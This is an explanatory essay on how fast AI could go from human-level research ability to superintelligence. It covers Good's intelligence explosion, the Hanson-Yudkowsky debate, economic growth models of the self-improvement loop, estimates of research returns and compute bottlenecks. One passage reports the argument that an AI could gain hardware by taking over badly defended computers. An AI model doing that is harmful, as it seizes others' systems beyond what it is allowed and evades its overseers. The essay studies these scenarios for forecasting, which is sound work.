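# Fast or slow AI takeoff, and how far early signs of self-improvement should shorten timelines to superintelligence

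## What takeoff speed means and how the dispute began

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, and a slow one lasts several years or more. Takeoff ends with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. The main reason to expect a takeoff is that AI can do AI research. At the extreme, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work.

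Timelines are separate from takeoff speed. They are forecasts of when AI will reach a named milestone, and they leave open how quickly it advances afterwards. One forecaster might expect AI to match human researchers in 2028 and superintelligence to follow within six months. Another might agree on 2028 but expect superintelligence to take a further decade. A third might expect AI to match human researchers only in 2045, with superintelligence a few weeks later. People often confuse the two questions because "soon" and "fast" sound like the same prediction, but they call for different preparations. A long wait followed by a fast takeoff gives governments years to plan but almost no time to correct a mistake once the takeoff begins. A short wait followed by a slow takeoff gives them little time to plan but more time to correct mistakes. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest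 path to AGI* argues for the second combination and reports that the case for it was stronger than expected. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as broadly capable as a person.

### Good's argument

The dispute descends from an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and in Good's view better machines than itself. Those machines would be better designers still, and the process would repeat. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine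 would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some quotations of the passage drop this condition, but Vinge (1993) kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Good's argument is weakest where it relies on repeated improvement. A machine that designs better than any person can presumably improve on human designs, but each further improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit within two years, but if each takes 50% longer, progress slows down however clever the machines become. Good's argument doesn't establish which to expect, and most of the later disagreement about takeoff speed is over this question.

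Good also predicted that, more likely than not, someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That timeline was wrong, but this does little to weaken his argument about takeoff, which doesn't depend on when such a machine is built.

### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the explosion in a long exchange of blog posts, which appear together in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely rapid self-improvement of AI.)

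Yudkowsky argued from history. Natural selection produced brains, and brains produced science and technology, but in each case whatever did the improving stayed much the same while its products got better. People today think with the same brain structures as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would break that pattern, because the improver would improve too. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared the change to reinvesting a bond's returns in more bonds instead of holding a fixed investment, so that growth compounds rather than following a straight line. Yudkowsky argued that such a process should either level off or grow explosively. Growth would continue at a pace people find manageable only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which seemed unlikely to Yudkowsky.

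Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. An AI could suddenly acquire far more hardware by renting it or taking over badly defended computers. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in some five million years, whereas a successful program might spread onto five thousand times as many machines in five minutes. The gap between chimpanzees and humans also suggested to him that a few last changes to a mind can matter enormously, though he called this only a light suggestion because evolution had had time to make many changes.

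Readers of the same post raised a good objection: the growth constant in the compounding equation can take any value, so there is no mathematical line between slow and fast growth. Another reader asked how someone who claimed no ability to calculate the growth curve could rule out a gentle one. Yudkowsky replied that a person can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing the path of the object that has to pass through it. That reply is fair only if manageable growth rates are a narrow slice of the plausible ones, and Yudkowsky supported that premise more with intuition than with measurement. Yudkowsky's claim about speed was also less strict than its reputation suggests. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written the same winter, Yudkowsky allowed that the argument would still hold if a foom took two years.

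Hanson, an economist, approached the question through an imaginary company named UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. To consider whether an investor should believe such a plan could work, he looked at Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If tools that improve tools could let a small group pull far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team was well placed to do so, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a wide community of builders and users. He also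 argued that information leaks between competitors far more than it once did, so the winners of the farming and industrial revolutions pulled ahead of their rivals by much less than the first humans had.

Hanson then argued that Yudkowsky's own history counted against him. If changes to the improver matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but the three transitions look about equally large in the growth record.

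Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because the team's tools only slightly improved the minds that did the designing. This seems right as far as it goes. Engelbart's engineers had better screens but the same brains, so their failure is weak evidence about a system that can replace the engineers. It is better evidence for Hanson's other point, that a lone project rarely gets ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky and Hanson were disputing both how steep the growth would be and whether it would happen in one place. A takeoff could be very fast and still involve many firms and countries.

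### Putting numbers on fast and slow

Neither side had defined a fast takeoff. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom treated speed as the effort going into improvement divided by how hard the system is to improve, and thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Most people would now call an eight-month takeoff fast, but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale, as is a five-year one.

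In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test that anyone could in principle check against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year doubling takes about 23 years. If growth climbs to 20%, stays there for four years and only later reaches 100%, takeoff is slow. It is fast if growth runs at 5% for three years, reaches 30% in the fourth and hits 100% in the fifth, because output rises by only about half in the four years before it doubles in one.

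Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world nearly as much. Systems good enough for 50% annual growth should therefore come before systems good enough for 100%, probably by years. He likewise argued that before an AI that improves itself rapidly, there will be a cruder one that improves itself less rapidly. This challenges Good's argument, which starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything and leaves out the machines that come just before it.

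Christiano considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to the rule, and the comparison of humans with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. If the cruder AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use and the next step would come as a shock. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at science, while companies will select every generation of AI for usefulness. This reply weakens the analogy but does not refute it, and in later discussion Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff, by the same economic test, at about 30%.

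Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the economy, which can lag behind its capabilities because firms and governments take time to adopt new technology. AI could improve steadily for several years, with few people using it for anything that noticeably affects world output, and then reach superintelligence. That would count as a fast takeoff under the test even though capabilities had risen smoothly. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* deal with this by separating capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI itself improves, from impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects on the world grow.

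### Why a slow takeoff can arrive sooner

Christiano's sense of "slow" has caused much confusion because it describes how gradual the takeoff is, and a more gradual takeoff can reach superintelligence earlier. As an invented example, suppose superintelligence requires twenty years of research at the pace people manage alone. In the first scenario, AI doesn't help researchers until the very end, so the work takes about twenty years and the last stretch is sudden. In the second, people work alone for five years, then AI raises the pace to one and a half times the unaided rate for four years, and then to three times that rate for three years. That makes 5 + 6 + 9 = 20 years of progress in twelve calendar years. The second scenario has the slower takeoff but reaches superintelligence eight years earlier. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects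 to the term for this reason.

Christiano had written that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact sooner, and Yudkowsky (2021) called the phrasing disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today, than people who expect a fast one. The effects come "earlier" only relative to when superintelligence comes within reach, and the two camps disagree about when that is. In the invented case, someone who expects a sudden takeoff may also think that eight years of research will be enough, and superintelligence would then arrive sooner in the sudden takeoff than in the slow one.

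Both points are sound. If the amount of remaining research is fixed, earlier help from AI means that research finishes sooner. But forecasters disagree about how much research remains, and those who expect a sudden takeoff often also believe that little is left to discover. So we cannot infer a person's timelines from their view of takeoff speed, or vice versa.

The word "gradual" can also mislead, because a continuous takeoff can still be fast. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his central estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, and compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope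 is continuous but still terrifying.

### How a company develops a frontier model

AI could speed up its own development by helping to build frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Companies build these models through a cycle of four kinds of work.

Researchers first think of changes that might make a model better or cheaper to train, such as a different internal structure, a better mix of training text, or a new kind of practice problem. Someone then has to turn each idea into code, both the few lines that express the change and the much larger body of software that keeps thousands of chips working on a single job. Next, the team trains small models with and without the change and compares them, then repeats the comparison at larger sizes, because some changes that help a small model don't help a large one. Most ideas fail at this stage. The rest go into a large training run,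 which can occupy a great many chips for weeks or months. The model first learns to predict text, and is then trained on tasks where a program or another model can score its answers. Staff watch the run for faults and test the finished model, and what they learn suggests the next round of ideas.

AI can help at every stage, though unevenly, and most obviously with writing and debugging code. It can also read the research literature, propose changes, analyse results, monitor overnight runs, and write or grade practice problems for its successor. It cannot make a given chip calculate faster, but it can waste less of the chip's time by making software more efficient or choosing better what to test. Choosing well is much of what researchers mean by "research taste", and it is harder to score than code that either runs or crashes.

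### Dating the same milestone

The most commonly used milestones roughly follow these stages. Several come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | What it may still lack for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding in an AI project, in place of its programmers | Judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth the effort |
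| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of AI research, better than people | Expertise in other fields |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | All white-collar work | A wide margin over the best people |
| Superintelligence | Nearly every cognitive task, much better than the best people | |

A SAR is the natural starting point for measuring takeoff because it decides what to build, which an automated coder leaves to people. It could still be bad at work outside AI research, such as law.

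One person's estimate of takeoff speed can change with the choice of starting point. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 25% when counting from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work across the world economy. The figure fell to about 10% when counting from AI that could do a fifth of AI research to AI that could do all of it. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before other work, so under the first definition the acceleration is already well under way when counting starts.

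Two forecasters can seem to disagree because they are dating different milestones. One might say 2029, meaning the automated coder, and another 2033, meaning TED-AI. If the first expects SAR a year and a half after the automated coder and TED-AI two and a half years after that, both expect TED-AI in 2033. Forecasters can also agree on when a milestone will arrive but disagree about what follows. Two might both expect SAR in 2030, but one expects superintelligence eight months later and the other expects it in the 2040s.

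## Modelling the feedback loop between AI and AI research

Good's argument left open whether AI would get better at finding improvements faster than the improvements got harder to find. Economists already had a model of how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Charles Jones's 1995 version of that model to AI.

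### The growth equation

Let S stand for software efficiency, which is how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. "Software" here covers everything other than the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Let R stand for research effort. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

R^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the research effort gives twice the progress. λ is probably lower than 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make S grow half as fast once S has quadrupled.

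Better software does little to increase the number of human researchers, so with a fixed staff progress slows down. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up with no extra chips or people if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so the dividing line is r = 1.

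Researchers can estimate this ratio from historical data. If S has grown at a steady rate while R was also growing, the extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. In that case, λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S, so r is the growth rate of S divided by that of R. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

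*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson and Daniel Eth wrote for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the same point with a toy case that doesn't use exponents. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed kept growing by half each time, every later doubling would be over within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

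Suppose the first doubling of S takes four months and β is 0.5. Each later doubling then takes 2^(0.5−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Idealised total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 4.0, 4.3, 4.6, 4.9 | None, because the doublings keep lengthening |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 4.0, 3.7, 3.5, 3.2 | About 60 months |
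| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 4.0, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4 | About 14 months |

The terms in each series shrink by a constant factor, so the total is finite and equals the first term divided by one minus that factor. For λ = 1, the total is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 14 months.

An r above 1 does not guarantee a fast takeoff. A thousandfold gain in efficiency, which is ten doublings, takes about 13 months with r = 2, 30 months with r = 1.2 and 56 months with r = 0.8. But the first three doublings take about 11 months with r = 1.2 and about 13 with r = 0.8, so someone inside the company could easily go a year without being able to tell which of these two cases they were in.

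How sharply growth speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β, while their ratio, r, determines only whether it speeds up at all. If λ were 0.6 and β 0.3, r would again be 2, but the idealised total would be about 21 months instead of 14.

### Why the doublings stop

No real system could get through endless doublings in 14 months. With r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about four hours, but companies currently need weeks or months to train a new model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows more generally that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop, falls rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes three months, and the first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight and so on, growth is faster than exponential but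 efficiency is still finite on every date. Ord argues that people have neglected this kind of growth, and that models borrowed from economics make infinite growth in finite time look easier to reach than it is.

Forethought's answer to the problem of training time is that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If efficiency rises thirtyfold, a company could make its runs three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left to build a better model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That seems reasonable for the first several doublings, but the delay matters a great deal for predicting whether takeoff would last six months or two years.

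There is also a limit to what software can do on any fixed set of chips. At that limit, more research achieves nothing and r is zero, so r must fall below 1 before software gets there. Nobody knows how far this limit lies above human-level AI. Forethought expects a lot of room, partly because humans were the first animals clever enough to do science and are unlikely to be the cleverest possible. It also expects that training the first AI that can do all of AI research will take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave plenty of room to make AI more efficient. This links timelines to takeoff speed, because if AI automates research soon, software will have had less time to approach its limits and r is more likely to still be above 1.

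Some parts of the software could reach their limits much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary steps, where AI can improve only one. If each step uses half the computing, even a perfect improvement to one can at most double overall efficiency. They call the resulting short burst of progress a growth spurt. They also doubt that S raises every ability equally. AI might become very good at tasks that a program can check, including many in AI research, while improving slowly at tasks that depend on judgement or scarce data. The loop could then keep accelerating progress within AI research while leaving much of the economy almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

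The equation describes how growth changes after AI takes over the research, but takeoff speed depends just as much on how fast progress is then. Forethought put the doubling time of AI software at about six months in early 2025. The chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so full automation would suddenly increase research effort, and Forethought guesses that the doubling time would fall to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. By Forethought's rough comparison, that is similar to the current yearly improvement from software, better chips and higher spending combined. Such a year can be dangerous even though progress is slowing, because the AI is already as good as human researchers when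 it begins. If r = 3 instead, the first doubling still takes a month, but the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Estimating r

Forethought's estimate of r starts from studies by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. For computer vision, Epoch AI compared growth in the training efficiency of image-recognition programs between 2012 and 2022 with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

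For algorithms in general, Forethought estimated an r of about 4 by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

Most of these figures measure the compute needed to match earlier results. They leave out changes that give AI new abilities, and methods such as fine-tuning that add to the gains from better training. Forethought judged that each omission could plausibly as much as double r, and its best guess for AI software was 1 to 4. It then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers made the past gains while their supply of chips for experiments was growing quickly.

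This last range includes both fading and explosive growth, and the adjustments that produced it are large enough to move an estimate from one to the other, as halving an r of 1.5 does. Forethought's conclusion that an explosion is at least decently likely if hardware stays fixed is a fair reading of its evidence, but it depends mostly on judgement about how much to adjust r.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated r more simply and got about 1. They used Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, cuts the computing needed to reach a given ability to a third each year. They also assumed that research effort triples each year, since staff numbers at the leading companies have been growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Efficiency and research effort therefore grow at the same rate, which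 gives an r of 1, the dividing line.

Other published estimates of progress give very different values of r. One estimate, which covers all of AI development, including what happens after pretraining, is that progress is tenfold a year. Dividing that growth rate by the same growth in effort gives an r of about 2.1. Another study found progress of only 1.5-fold a year for small models, which gives an r of about 0.4, and 2.5-fold for the largest, which gives about 0.8.

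Research effort is also hard to measure. A headcount gives a star researcher and a new recruit equal weight, and it leaves out the chips that run experiments and the AI that already does some of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting that as research effort would lower r, but nobody outside the company knows how large the share has become. An r estimated from the past, when people did the research with ever more chips, also may not hold in a future where AI does it with a fixed number. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to test how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results were inconclusive.

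The most recent attempt, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), uses simulation to deal with some of this uncertainty. It separates two ways in which better AI helps research. More capable AI can take over a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient AI gets more done per chip on the tasks it already does. In the model, a software explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. Recent data suggest that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is close to the required rate. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty over the outcome is the rate of efficiency progress, which accounts for 45% of it. The result is close to even mostly because outsiders know so little about that rate, and AI companies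 could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing what they know.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario, divides takeoff into steps between milestones. For each step, it estimates how long people would need to do the software research without AI's help and with no additional training compute, and then how much faster the research would go with AI. This speedup is called the progress multiplier, which is the rate of AI progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

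The starting point is the superhuman coder, a demanding version of the automated coder. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best programmer. The next milestones are the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then the superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best people at AI research, and finally superintelligence in general.

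| Milestone reached | Progress multiplier | Central estimate of the time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance that no time is needed | 1.5 to 10 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

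For the first multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make research as a whole only five times as fast. It would speed up coding perhaps a hundredfold, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The 15% chance of no gap covers the possibility that coding is the last skill AI lacks, in which case the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

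A simulation then draws values from these ranges and raises the multiplier gradually between milestones. In the median result, superintelligence arrives about a year after the superhuman coder. The central estimates in the table add up to 118 years of unaided human work, so the forecast depends on AI doing that work in about a year. The forecast's 80% range runs from about three months to more than seventy years.

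The median is short mainly because the later multipliers are large. From one row to the next, the human-only time rises by about a factor of five and the multiplier by a factor of five to ten, so each step still takes little calendar time. As with λ and β, the result depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty, and here it grows a little faster. A rough calculation from the central values alone gives a takeoff of about ten months. If the last two multipliers were 50 and 100 instead of 250 and 2,000, it would give a little over two years.

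Nobody has data on the multiplier of an AI far better than every human researcher, and a multiplier of 2,000 on a fixed stock of chips is a large claim. In a note added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland said that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable given how little evidence there is. Even for the first of the three steps, which is the best understood, they estimated 0.3 years, while four forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55. The AI Futures Model, which covers both timelines and takeoff, replaced the forecast on 31 December 2025.

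### Is the loop strong enough today?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that on the best current data the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic, still expects AI to improve extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies. He credits his chart of the loop's strength to a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all his co-authors belong. But in their own published figures, the shortfall is less than a factor of two.

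Cunningham and colleagues add to the standard model an estimate of how much research effort rises when software efficiency doubles. They needed this estimate because doubling efficiency does not double research effort while people still do much of the work. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated from past models that doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. With r equal to 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the company's research effort, which works out at about 15% more effort for each point.

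To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 50%, short of the required 100%.

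Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount, because research also depends on experiments. This probably explains most of the gap between their figure and Naam's. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, a five- to tenfold shortfall corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points. That is roughly the lower end of what technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems. Getting the same shortfall by changing r would require a value between about 0.2 and 0.35, far below Epoch AI's central estimates for any field. The choice between "almost twice" and "five to ten times" therefore depends mainly on how much faster research at the leading companies has actually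 become.

Naam also argues from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time, and in July 2026 the length of task they could complete with 80% success was about 15 minutes. Naam compares this with the roughly four hours extrapolated from benchmarks for a recent OpenAI model, and with about 11 hours in the *AI 2027* scenario for the same month. He acknowledges that the tasks differ in kind. The comparison is good evidence that AI was still some way from doing research alone in mid-2026, and therefore that the loop was weak. But we can infer very little from it about r, which governs what happens once AI does all the research.

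Forethought and Naam are partly answering different questions. Forethought asks whether progress would speed up after full automation, and assumes that doubling efficiency would then double the research workforce. Naam's figure is for a loop in which people still choose the direction and fix the mistakes. Both could be right, because a loop that is several times too weak to sustain itself today could do so later if r is above 1 and AI takes over the remaining tasks.

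Cunningham and colleagues also expect the value of an ECI point to rise, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation therefore does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would produce such an acceleration without a major conceptual breakthrough. That further claim requires r to be below 1, and estimates of r vary too widely to support much confidence either way.

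According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They concluded from an economic model of the feedback loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

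The rising cost is evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion can still happen when it is. In Forethought's toy case of runaway growth, each doubling required more work than the last but still finished sooner. With r = 2, total research effort has to grow by about 40% for each doubling of efficiency, so a company paying people to do the research would see its costs rise. Rising costs would be strong evidence against an explosion only if they showed that research effort had to more than double for each doubling of efficiency. The model's assumption about who does the research also matters. When people do it, every extra unit of effort requires another salary, but once AI does it, better software supplies some of the effort at no extra cost.

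Some economists are much less sceptical. Anton Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, co-wrote the theory on which Cunningham and colleagues built their model. In Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

Even if r for software is below 1, AI could still feed back on itself through hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps manufacture more of them. Past returns to research look higher for chips than for software. Forethought's earlier analysis cites an r of about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that this may be somewhat too high. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop through money, since more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more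 chips and data. All of these loops are slower than the software loop, because someone has to make the chips, and often build the factories first. An explosion that depended on them would probably start more slowly and would give outsiders more time to notice.

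## What could slow the loop: compute, data and unautomated work

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity that rises as AI improves. Real research also needs chips for experiments, data to learn from and someone to decide what to try, and better software doesn't automatically supply more of these. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about such obstacles in August and September 2025. Limits on compute came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

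These counts show which obstacles researchers think about, but not how common each view is in the field. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and someone who never mentioned data may still consider it a limit. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. We can't tell from this split which group is right, because company staff see results that outsiders don't, but people who expect fast progress are also more likely to join these companies.

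### Work that still needs people

Speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the rest. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to nine and the other ten remain, so the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster overall. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take ten days, a speedup of ten times at most.

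The usual reply is that the unautomated share won't stay at 10%. If AI takes over half of the remaining work at the same tenfold speed, the project takes 14.5 days and the maximum speedup rises from 10 to 20. If only 1% is left for people, the maximum is 100. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage.

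Whether the share shrinks like that is hard to check. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concluded that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. But the group, which includes OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, also said that the field has no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the rest.

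There is at least one observed case of unautomated work becoming a constraint. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that human code review had become a new bottleneck. If reviewing a day's code used to take an hour and people still read every line at the same pace, reviewing eight times as much takes a full working day.

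Anthropic now has an AI reviewer check every proposed code change for faults. The company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That was a hard test, because human engineers had missed all of those bugs. But it doesn't show whether the AI catches everything a human reviewer would, which Anthropic would need to know before removing people from the process. The company also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so relieving one bottleneck may expose another.

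The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects such losses to grow. His March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, describes a researcher who gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents. Some people could get more out of 30 or 40 agents, but few could think up 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions, so each extra copy adds less. And people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential, though still fast enough to disrupt society.

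Lambert's essay gives reasons for these losses but doesn't measure them. The point about thinking up tasks is strongest while people do it, but agents have begun to delegate work to other agents. Lambert thinks AI managers will soon run into the same problem. That is possible, but we can't infer it from the limits of human attention.

If human work is the limit, making the automated part faster will barely speed up a company's overall progress. Work will pile up at the steps people still do, with finished code waiting longer for approval and experiment results going unread. Companies will also compete harder for the few people who can clear the backlog, even while reporting that AI does nearly everything else. Shorter reviews with no increase in faults would suggest that the human share is shrinking. Outsiders can see little of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating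 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's investigation of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### More researchers on the same chips

If AI took over everything a researcher now does, a company would have vastly more researchers but no more chips. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. The estimate divides the first figure by the second, and assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

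These researchers would all need to run experiments to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. With a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, each would have a thousandth of the computing time.

How much the extra researchers add depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A team with more time to think might design better experiments, or get the same answer from a smaller experiment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of chips to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips. Chips and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, meaning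 a shortage of either limits progress.

The table shows the factor by which total research effort grows when a company gains researchers but no chips. It uses the standard formula and assumes that researchers and chips start out equally important.

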